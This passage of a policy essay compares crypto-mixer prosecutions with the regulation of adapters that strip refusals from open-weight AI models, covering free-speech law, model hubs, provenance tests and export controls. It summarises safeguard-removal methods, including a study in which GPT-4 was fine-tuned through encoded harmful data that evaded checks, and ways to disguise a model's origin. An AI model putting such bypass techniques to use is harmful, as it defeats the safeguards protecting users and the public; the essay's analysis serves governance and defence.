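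The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The next month a judge in Texas held that the designation was unlawful and barred the department from reimposing it. The ruling was about who owns software, not whether it is harmful, which makes it awkward for a regulator. The developers had put the contracts beyond this particular law by giving up control of them.

### What happened to use

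The sanctions had a large effect at first. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, measured a 68% fall in money going into Tornado Cash over the next 30 days. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found an immediate and lasting drop in transaction volume and the variety of users, though the service kept running.

Use of Tornado Cash later recovered strongly, while it was still under sanctions. Deposits in the first half of 2024 came to about $1.9 billion, roughly 50% more than in all of 2023, according to the data firm Flipside. The price of ether had risen a great deal between the two periods, so the number of coins deposited grew much less.

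The sanctions on Tornado Cash seem to have deterred law-abiding users more than criminals. Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, was already under sanctions and so had less reason to stay away. It first moved to a Bitcoin mixer called Sinbad, which American and European authorities seized in November 2023. Elliptic reported that the group was using Tornado Cash again by March 2024.

Many of the firms that add transactions to Ethereum's record cooperated with the controls by refusing to include payments involving Tornado Cash. A refusal only delayed a payment until a less cautious firm took its turn. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for such a payment rose from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to 29 seconds in November.

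There is much less evidence about the delisting. No careful study of use since March 2025 appears to exist, and total deposits would be hard to interpret because one large theft can account for much of a month's total. Researchers would need to count ordinary users separately from the amount of money deposited, since the sanctions had affected those users most.

### Running a service

The prosecutions differ mainly in how much the defendants did after writing the code. Bitcoin Fog was an old-fashioned mixer whose operator took customers' coins, mixed them and charged a fee. A jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of running it, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. He denied being the operator, so his appeal was largely about identification. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court found the forensic evidence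 linking him to the service reliable enough. The case is almost no guide to how courts treat publishing software.

The developers of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, did more than publish software. Their free app let people hold bitcoin privately and never gave the developers control of the coins. But they also ran a server that organised CoinJoins, in which several users combine their payments into one transaction so that an observer can't tell whose money went where. They earned more than $6 million in fees from this service, and prosecutors had messages in which the two men encouraged criminals to use it.

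Police arrested Rodriguez and Hill in April 2024 and seized the server. In July 2025 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that they knew handled criminal proceeds. That November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would consider pardoning Rodriguez. Because of the guilty pleas, no appeals court has decided whether someone who never holds a customer's money can be a money transmitter.

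Seizing Samourai's server immediately stopped its mixing, whereas no order could have immediately stopped mixing through Tornado Cash's contracts. But the seizure did not stop mixing in general, as anonymous programmers used Samourai's published code to build a successor, Ashigaru, and restarted the same kind of mixing in 2025. The company behind a rival, Wasabi Wallet, closed its coordinating server in June 2024, a few weeks after the arrests, and other people began running servers for Wasabi users.

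One of them, known as Kruw, now dominates. Torpey (2026) reports in *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* that Kruw's server handled 99.9% of the tracked volume of this kind of mixing in part of November 2026. Over 11 days, about 2,065 bitcoin (around $147 million) from the $387.5 million theft from the exchange Bitget went into such mixes. If nearly all of it passed through Kruw's server, the thief supplied about 60% of the new bitcoin the server received.

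The Secret Service named the server in a public alert in 2025 and warned that knowingly mixing illicit funds is a crime. Kruw was still celebrating the service's growth on social media in November 2026. Critics say he could exclude coins from known thefts, since his server decides which coins to accept. Kruw replies that the server cannot distinguish a thief from the rightful owner, and says, "You can't prove you've been robbed." That answer is weak when an exchange has announced the theft and tracing firms have published the addresses. Torpey recounts a better answer from the developer Peter Todd, who argues that every tool for anonymity has criminals among its users, and so does encryption.

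### Publishing and maintaining code

The Tornado Cash cases are a harder test because the defendants could not control the core of the software. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian programmer living near Amsterdam, two days after the American sanctions. According to heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*, investigators found him through his documented work on GitHub, which he had not tried to hide and did not deny.

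On 14 May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. According to de Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court found that he had "developed and maintained" a tool that people used to launder over $2 billion. Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024) reports that one of the judges called it "a tool intended for criminals". The conviction had a much broader basis than the Samourai case, because the court treated the mixing itself as laundering and the developers as responsible for it.

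Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares this to charging a carmaker because a robber escaped in one of its cars. She also asks, in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), whether a programmer should be responsible "in eternity" for code that nobody can change and that people still use. The fund campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, but her point is strong because a prison sentence can't make Pertsev stop the contracts.

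The comparison with a carmaker is less convincing for the years when Pertsev was still working on Tornado Cash. Prosecutors argued that the developers knew about the laundering and could have blocked known criminal wallets from the website, even if they could not block them from the contracts (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Tornado Cash developer sentenced to more than five years imprisonment*). The force of that argument depends largely on how many criminals used the website. In L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* (2025), a programmer who attended a preliminary appeal hearing said the prosecution's evidence on this consisted of 123 records from one relayer over one week. The defence called the sample too small. Even a perfect filter on the website might have stopped very little, because a capable hacker could send transactions straight to the contracts.

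Pertsev left custody in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. When de Boer spoke in 2026, the court had not set a hearing date, and the discussion's moderator hoped for 2027. The American *Van Loon* ruling does not bind Dutch judges, though one of Pertsev's lawyers called it "relevant" the day after it came out, according to DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*.

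American prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Semenov was abroad and has not faced trial. At Storm's trial in New York in 2025, prosecutors focused on what the founders did around the contracts. They paid for the website, designed the relayer system and made money from a token, TORN, that rose in value as people used the service. Storm's lawyers replied that he never held anyone's money and could not have stopped the hackers.

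On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

The Justice Department has become more cautious about such cases. In April 2025 it told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior official said that writing code "without ill intent" is not a crime, and that the department would not bring the same charge against developers of truly decentralised software who never control users' money. The next administration can withdraw this policy.

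No American court has punished someone only for publishing encryption or mixing software. Zimmermann came closest, but he was never charged. The American convictions all involved a server, a website or fees, and even the Dutch court stressed that Pertsev had maintained the tool.

### Adapters do not need a crowd

A person who uploads one adapter and leaves has no server to seize and usually no income to forfeit, and so is more like Zimmermann than like the Samourai developers. Someone who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, updates it for each new model and takes donations from users looks more like Storm, and would be just as easy to find. Prosecutors would still need an offence to charge, and the mixer convictions depended on laws about handling money that have no obvious counterpart for altering a model.

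Tornado Cash kept running while Pertsev, one of its developers, was in jail, and adapters already in circulation would likewise remain available after an arrest. Arrests might do more to slow new work, because every new open-weight model needs its own altered version, whereas Tornado Cash's contracts needed no further attention. Scaring off the few people who maintain the best tools could therefore matter more than it did for mixers. But Ashigaru and Kruw stepped in after earlier mixing services closed, which is reason to doubt that any gap would last long.

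Adapters are in some ways harder to suppress than mixers. The sanctions frightened lawful users away from Tornado Cash, which made it less private for the criminals who stayed because they had fewer people to hide among. An adapter works equally well if only one person has it. Anyone can also see that an address received money from Tornado Cash, so an exchange can refuse to turn that money into dollars. Text from a model with its refusals removed carries no such mark, and its user doesn't need a business like an exchange to make use of it.

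The encryption controls worked for as long as they did because people mostly used what came with their browser. Most users of AI models likewise accept the safeguards they are given, so a rule that affects what developers ship can influence many people, though it won't stop anyone who looks for an alternative. In the 1990s, however, such a rule made ordinary users less secure, and the companies that had to apply it lobbied to end it. Rules that keep safeguards in place would not make users less secure, but companies could well lobby against them if they made American models harder to sell than Chinese ones. Governments considering export controls on AI models would face the same complaint.

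## Does free-speech law protect sharing an adapter?

Someone accused of publishing a harmful adapter could argue, as programmers did about encryption in the 1990s, that sharing the file is speech. The argument matters much more in the United States than in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, but it lets governments restrict expression by law where this is "necessary in a democratic society", for instance to prevent crime. Judges weigh the restriction against its purpose. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights considered Sweden's convictions of two founders of The Pirate Bay. It accepted that the convictions interfered with free expression, because the site helped people exchange information, but found them justified. A European court could likewise accept that sharing an adapter is speech and still uphold a conviction for it.

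Whether free-speech law protects sharing an adapter could matter a great deal in the United States. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and lists no exceptions, so judges have worked out its limits case by case.

### Rules about messages and rules about functions

American judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it doesn't, the government usually needs only a rational reason for its law. If it does, judges ask why the law applies to the activity.

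A law that applies because of what somebody says normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. A law that restricts expression only as a side effect of another purpose faces intermediate scrutiny. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict much more expression than that interest requires. This test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law protected the draft system, whatever message the burning conveyed.

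Software is hard to classify because the same text can explain an idea to a person and operate a machine. A ban on programs can target their function, such as unlocking DVDs, or the expression they produce, such as jokes about the president.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Three appeals courts considered this problem between 1999 and 2001. The first two cases were about encryption exports and the third was about a program that unlocked DVDs.

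In *Bernstein*, the majority distinguished source code, which people write and can read, from object code, the version a computer runs. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them, so the majority treated it as expression even though a computer could also use it. A dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics also showed it to one another. Judges still cite the ruling, although it never became final.

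In *Junger*, the court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function would matter only at the next stage, when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the government's reasons. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

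Orin Kerr, a law professor, thought this reasoning would count too much as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes his example of a new padlock. Handing somebody the lock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the lock speech. By the same logic, robbing a bank would be speech because it shows people how to do it.

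In *Corley*, the court decided whether code was speech by looking at who was communicating with whom. It said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, while what a program communicates to its user may or may not be. But the First Amendment covers code that programmers share with each other, whether it is source code or object code. Corley, who had posted the DVD program, still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because it was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs. A person who publishes an adapter could likewise lose even if a judge agrees that the file is speech.

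### The gun-file rulings

Judge Krause (2026), writing for an appeals court in Philadelphia in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the idea that all code is speech. Defense Distributed had challenged New Jersey's ban on giving gun files to unlicensed people. Krause found it misleading to compare code to a musical score, because code, unlike a score, often has a purely functional use. She noted that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' free speech.

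Under Krause's ruling, the publisher must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Judges consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. She drew on an older case that distinguished a book about mushrooms, which is expression, from an aeronautical chart, which a pilot uses more like a compass.

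Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining what the files contained or how people used them. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The appeals court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech, or what level of scrutiny New Jersey's law should face. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treats the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, because it confirms that code can qualify for protection.

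Two weeks later a federal judge in Florida called the Philadelphia court's approach persuasive and used it to deny temporary relief in another gun-file case, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. That account comes from Defense Distributed's lawyers, who have asked the Supreme Court to take their own case. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that judges should consider a file's function only after accepting that the First Amendment covers it, as in *Junger*. The order matters because under *Junger* the government must justify its law, while under Krause's ruling the publisher must first produce facts about expressive use, which is hard for a hobbyist without a lawyer.

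New Jersey filed its opposition in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket. By early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. They could hear it without addressing code, because the petition's other question is whether the case belonged in Texas.

### The dispute over weights

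No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. The closest decisions concern what models write. In 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit on free-speech grounds. The judge refused because the company had not explained why a language model's words are speech, and the case later settled. Barthold (2026) criticizes that decision in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails. He may well be right about a model's answers, but it doesn't follow that the weights are speech, since a printing press produces speech without being speech itself.

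Rozenshtein argues that model weights generally are not speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly tell a computer how to process an input. Anyone who knows a little Python can read the code for a small model, but even an expert can't tell what its weights mean by looking at them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights*, describing sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

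Mark and Scher (2025) think, in *Governing AI R&D*, that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but likely doesn't protect the weights, which resemble object code. They overstate their support from *Bernstein* by writing that the court found object code not to be expressive, when it expressed no opinion on the question. *Corley* also poses a problem for their view, since under that ruling even object code can be speech between programmers. Researchers who exchange weights to study them could make a similar claim.

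Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, nearly reverses this ranking. He would generally apply only intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict algorithms, because algorithms are instructions. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict a language model's weights, because he regards the weights as data representing a huge collection of speech that people chose and arranged. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

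Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by saying that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. But a CD player recovers the song that somebody recorded, while a language model usually produces new text and will argue either side of a question on request. Paradis accepts this difference but argues that it doesn't matter, because the Supreme Court protects music that conveys no definite idea.

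Rozenshtein better describes what people do with weights, which is mostly to run them. But Paradis rightly warns that a government could control what models say by regulating how companies build them. He cites China, where officials audit models' training data and test their answers for political acceptability. An American court would surely strike down a law against models that criticise the president, whether or not it considered weights to be speech. A limit on models that can break into computer networks would be much closer to the DVD law in *Corley*. The outcome may therefore depend more on why a law restricts weights than on whether weights are speech.

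### One person's adapter

Most of this debate concerns companies that train on trillions of words, but an individual may choose or even write every example in a small training set. The blogger who trained a model on old posts has, in one respect, a better free-speech claim than Meta, because the blogger wrote the training data and the model imitates the blogger's voice.

Choosing training data is probably expressive, at least when done carefully. Copyright law protects a compiler's selection and arrangement even when the items have no copyright. But people can also make expressive choices when building something functional. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose look may be expressive although its lift shafts are not. A city can require fire exits even if the architect thinks they spoil the design.

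The free-speech argument is weakest for many of the adapters and merged models that worry lawmakers most. A person who removes a model's refusals with free software may choose only which model to alter. The resulting file does badly on Krause's factors because it consists of numbers that a computer reads, and their purpose is to change how another program behaves. A maker who wants to say something about censorship can say it better in the description on the download page.

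Some people upload adapters as a protest. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if the act of distributing weights itself expressed a message, such as opposition to AI regulation. But he thinks the government would still win under the draft-card test if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if the restriction went no further than necessary.

Hobbyists could also rely on free-speech arguments that apply to companies. Barthold counts guardrails among the editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values raises First Amendment problems. If a company expresses itself by deciding what its model will refuse, a hobbyist arguably does the same by deciding that a copy should refuse less.

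This could cause trouble for a broad ban on removing safeguards. Companies train models to refuse much that is legal to write, such as explicit fiction or insulting jokes. A law that made it a crime to undo those refusals would be hard to defend as a rule about function, because it would prevent only a change in the words the model produces. The government could more easily defend a ban on adapters that help a model write working malware or make a biological weapon, since it could point to what the malware or the weapon does. Legislators who want a rule to survive in court therefore have a reason to name the dangerous abilities instead of protecting every refusal a company builds in.

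Even a narrow ban on sharing adapters might leave it legal to share the materials for making one. The training script is source code, the examples are ordinary text, and a written guide is ordinary speech, so all three have a better claim to protection than the adapter. A stranger could use them to make a new adapter in minutes. The protection is not absolute. Paradis notes that appeals courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on making illegal drugs and on murder for hire. But instructions for removing refusals also help people who test models for weaknesses, which would make a ban on them harder to justify.

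### Publishing, making and using

New Jersey's law has separate offences for distributing gun files and for printing a gun. Only the first raised a free-speech question, because a person who prints a gun at home isn't communicating anything to anyone. Separating distribution from use works less well for adapters, because people use a language model to produce writing.

Governments can restrict speech by restricting its tools, so a ban on making adapters may be more than a rule about conduct, even though training one and keeping it private communicates nothing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the large quantities of ink and paper that newspapers used. A novelist who trains an adapter because commercial models won't write violent scenes could make a similar complaint against such a ban.

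Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights may violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. He adds that most users don't need the weights, because they use closed models or reach models through the cloud. That is true of ordinary ChatGPT users, but not of the novelist, who does need them.

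A ban on using an altered model at home might therefore face a stronger free-speech objection than a ban on publishing the file. Barthold relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films in his house. The Court has since let states punish possession of child sexual abuse material, so *Stanley* would not protect every use. Publishers could also invoke their users' rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a law that held booksellers responsible for obscene books without proof that they knew the contents, because booksellers who feared punishment would stock fewer lawful books.

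### Asking permission first

American judges distrust laws that require permission before publishing, known as prior restraints, more than laws that punish harmful publication afterward. Mark and Scher think that a secrecy order on AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint. Courts presume these unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient with a licensing system for releasing models, even if weights count as speech, provided the system has proper procedures.

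The main guide to those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and the court must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* majority objected to the encryption licensing rules largely because they lacked these limits. Officials had wide discretion, appeals within the government had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

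In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible for large developers, because protections such as deadlines and court review would be a fairly small burden on the government, and the first successful lawsuit could end a system without them.

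It would be much harder to apply to individuals. If an official worked 1,800 hours a year and spent one hour on each of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in March, reviewing them would take

113,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 63 years

of one person's work, for one company's family of models. An office that had to meet short deadlines would need a large staff or would have to approve most applications unread. Congress could exempt small modifications, but that would put nearly every adapter back outside the law. It could instead punish harmful publication afterwards, which avoids the rules on prior restraint but requires the authorities to find the publisher.

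## Could model hubs, cloud companies and payment firms do the enforcing?

A government could order the companies that adapter makers rely on to refuse them service. Such orders can substantially limit public listings and commercial services, but they do little to stop someone who already has the model and works offline.

### From download to payment

| Step | Firm involved | What the firm can see or stop | If the person uses their own machine |
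|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Model hub | Sees the account or internet address; could require a login or refuse | The hub sees the first download, but not a copy from a friend |
| Training | Cloud company, or a hub that trains adapters for users | Knows who is paying; sees the training data if it runs the training itself | Nobody sees it |
| Upload | Model hub | Sees the account and the file; could test or reject it | A private adapter needs no upload |
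| Hosting | Model hub | Counts downloads and receives complaints; could remove the file | People can pass the file on directly |
| Use | Company that runs models for customers | Sees requests and answers; could refuse to load the adapter | Nobody sees it |
| Payment | Card company, payment processor or subscription site | Sees buyer and seller; could close the account | A free adapter needs no payment |

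People can easily work with image models at home. A common one needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan. The hub can record the original model's download, but that record reveals little about how the model is used afterwards. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that an organisation may download a model once and then run a large service from that copy.

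Many people fine-tune models through a company even when they could do without one. Civitai, the main hub for image models, trains adapters for its users on rented hardware. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study by the cloud company Runpod that put the number of adapters at 868,069 a month. The figure comes from a supplier advertising its services, but it suggests that convenience keeps a lot of training on companies' computers.

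### How many altered models the hubs host

Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). (A repository is a page and its files, and one model may have several.) 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of repositories for models with safeguards removed, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for telltale words and had GPT-5 sort the results. This produced 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Without the datasets, that is about one in every 220 model repositories.

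10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, and its search could miss models that nobody advertised as altered. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj covered 8,608 altered models, but the two studies' methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate from their counts. In the 10a Labs data, people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

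Most of the makers (61%) had published only one altered model, so pursuing them individually would be slow. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and a hub could close them quickly. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face since the count, though it is unclear whether the company or the owner removed it. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere. Much of the copying is automated, so someone else could take over without much skill, but until then ordinary users would find new altered models harder to run.

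*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 image models on eight hubs that their makers advertised for uses that at least one major hub restricts. Of these, 22,806 were adapters. Civitai hosted 10,678 of the total and Hugging Face 621. The models are not necessarily illegal. About three-quarters were for sexual content, much of it lawful for adults, and over a third imitated protected characters. The paper's classifier put 935 in its category for deepfakes of real people and 1,105 in its category for sexual content involving minors.

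### Showing that one model comes from another

A hub that removes an altered model will want to remove its copies too. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Wang and colleagues want hubs to share hashes of models that break their rules. But changing a single weight or compressing the model changes the hash. People had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original that 10a Labs found.

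Comparing the weights themselves works better. Suppose someone merges a rank-16 adapter into a model and publishes the result as new. The hub can subtract the original developer's weights from the uploaded ones. In each matrix that the adapter changed, this leaves

(W + BA) − W = BA

which is the product of two thin matrices, a pattern that would practically never arise by chance. In the other matrices the difference is zero. Compression adds rounding errors, but the two sets of weights remain far more alike than those of separately trained models. An uploader can try to disguise the file by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the numbers around without changing any answers.

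In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also designed a version of the test to withstand attempts to disguise the relationship.

If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't inspect its weights. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena showed how to test whether such a model derives from another by comparing their answers. The test gives both models the same unfinished texts and records how often they produce the same next word. If they match much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the test flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all the descendants.

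The share of correct flags could be much lower on a hub, because most uploads have nothing to do with any particular model. Suppose a hub checks 100,000 uploads, of which 1,000 descend from a banned model. If the test finds 85% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags

0.85 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 99,000 = 850 + 990 = 1,840

models, more than half of them wrongly. The hub would need a second check before deleting anything. Descent also says nothing about harm, since a model for writing poetry and one for writing malware can have the same parent. The test is most useful when somebody has already found a harmful model and wants to find its copies.

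### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

Hugging Face forbids sexual content involving minors and restricts deepfakes of real people, but it has no general ban on removing refusals. Wang and colleagues note that it relies heavily on users to report violations. It sometimes acts against models that are merely offensive. In June 2022, for example, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTube presenter had fine-tuned on posts from a hateful part of 4chan, but copies stayed available on other sites.

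Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned models that imitate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The ban did not require anyone to identify individual adapter makers. Civitai's card processor still cut the site off in May over its other sexual content.

Users organised to save the banned models. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media, as cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Others went to an archive site that indexes models from many hubs and publishes no content rules. Nearly half of the models in the *Monet* study that first appeared in April 2025 appeared on this archive on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change.

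A few collectors could have caused the jump that Wang and colleagues call a migration, without any makers moving, because every model the researchers found on the archive was a copy from another hub. On Civitai, makers published 451 models of the kinds the researchers studied in April and 446 in May. By May 2026, 997 of the archive's 8,318 models, about 12%, had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

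The archive depends on Hugging Face to store many of its files. *Monet* traced 3,820 of them to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore remove a large part of the archive's stock by itself if it chose to look for it. Four in five of those repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice.

The hubs' removals did little to stop committed users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined 1,451 sexual models shared on 4chan and found that 98.7% came through one archive. The original hub had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

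These studies do not measure whether fewer people made such images after the ban. People who search Civitai for a celebrity's likeness should now find much less, and some of them will not look for an archive. But Civitai acted alone, and in Britain, blocking piracy sites moved users to legal services only when the blocks covered many sites at once.

Payment firms have more power over people who sell adapters than over hobbyists who give them away and so have no sales to lose. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 links in model descriptions to sites other than model hubs, and 43% of them led to sites where users pay for access. One group of 668 models was tied to a commission service with 914 completed orders. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to stop serving sellers of deepfake sexual images and the tools to make them. Sellers who switch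 to cryptocurrency will probably lose customers. But card companies have little reason to distinguish carefully between abusive and lawful sexual material, so pressure on them can lead to the removal of both.

### What the law requires of hubs

The main law in the European Union is the Digital Services Act. A hosting company is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. It must give people a way to report such content, but governments may not require it to monitor everything users upload. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must also assess and reduce wider risks, but Hugging Face has only 13 million users worldwide.

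These duties apply only to illegal content. An adapter for making child sexual abuse material might qualify, particularly now that the AI Act bans systems for producing it. A text adapter that only removes refusals probably would not, because no European rule clearly forbids it, and a hub could lawfully leave it up despite complaints. The archive site appears to be breaking the law if it serves Europeans without any way to report illegal files, but a regulator would have to find out who runs the site before it could enforce the law.

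American law requires less of these companies. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. No court appears to have decided whether this covers model weights. A hub would probably be protected if it only stored an adapter, but less so if it trained the adapter or used it to generate images, because Section 230 does not protect material that a company helps to create. It also does not block federal criminal charges or copyright claims, though *Cox v. Sony* has made copyright claims harder to win against a general-purpose service. A company that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it but need not search for it. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, but not the models that make them.

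Congress could require hubs to remove a narrow class of adapters after a complaint. Large hubs would probably comply, as they do with copyright notices. They would also face the usual incentive to delete anything that drew a complaint, including the work of researchers who study how safeguards fail.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It never finished the rule. The Remote Access Security Act, a newer bill still pending in June 2026, would let the department control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology, such as advanced chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this would probably require cloud companies to check their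 customers more closely.

Both proposals are for foreign organisations that rent a great many chips. The adapter in the earlier example took about 4 × 10^18 operations. A rented chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish it in

4 × 10^18 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 10,000 seconds

which is just under three hours. At two or three dollars an hour, the job would cost less than $10, and nothing about it would stand out. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine does not normally inspect what runs on it, and its business customers would object if it did. Identity checks would help mainly after the fact, if investigators had already traced an adapter to a rented machine and needed a name.

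A company that runs the training receives the data and can screen it. Spending one minute on each of Civitai's 868,069 monthly adapters would take human reviewers about 14,500 hours a month, the equivalent of full-time work for around 90 people. Most screening would therefore have to be automatic, and people can fool automatic checks. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service on harmful examples written in a code they had taught the model. The checks did not detect the harmful data, and the resulting model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Few hobbyists would go to that much trouble when they could train an open-weight model at home.

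### Export controls and the June 2026 directive

Governments have also tried treating access to a model as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the guardrails on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

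A single letter to Anthropic stopped the use of two models worldwide, because every user depended on servers that Anthropic controlled. The letter had no effect on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released for anyone to download in the same month.

The legal basis was much weaker. The department had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a worldwide restriction, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if the department already had this power.

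*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites the reversal as evidence that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, which may explain the reversal just as well.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June directive had an ideal chokepoint. After an open-weight model is released, a government can still act against the companies that sell advanced chips or run models for customers, but most hobbyists already have the chip they need.

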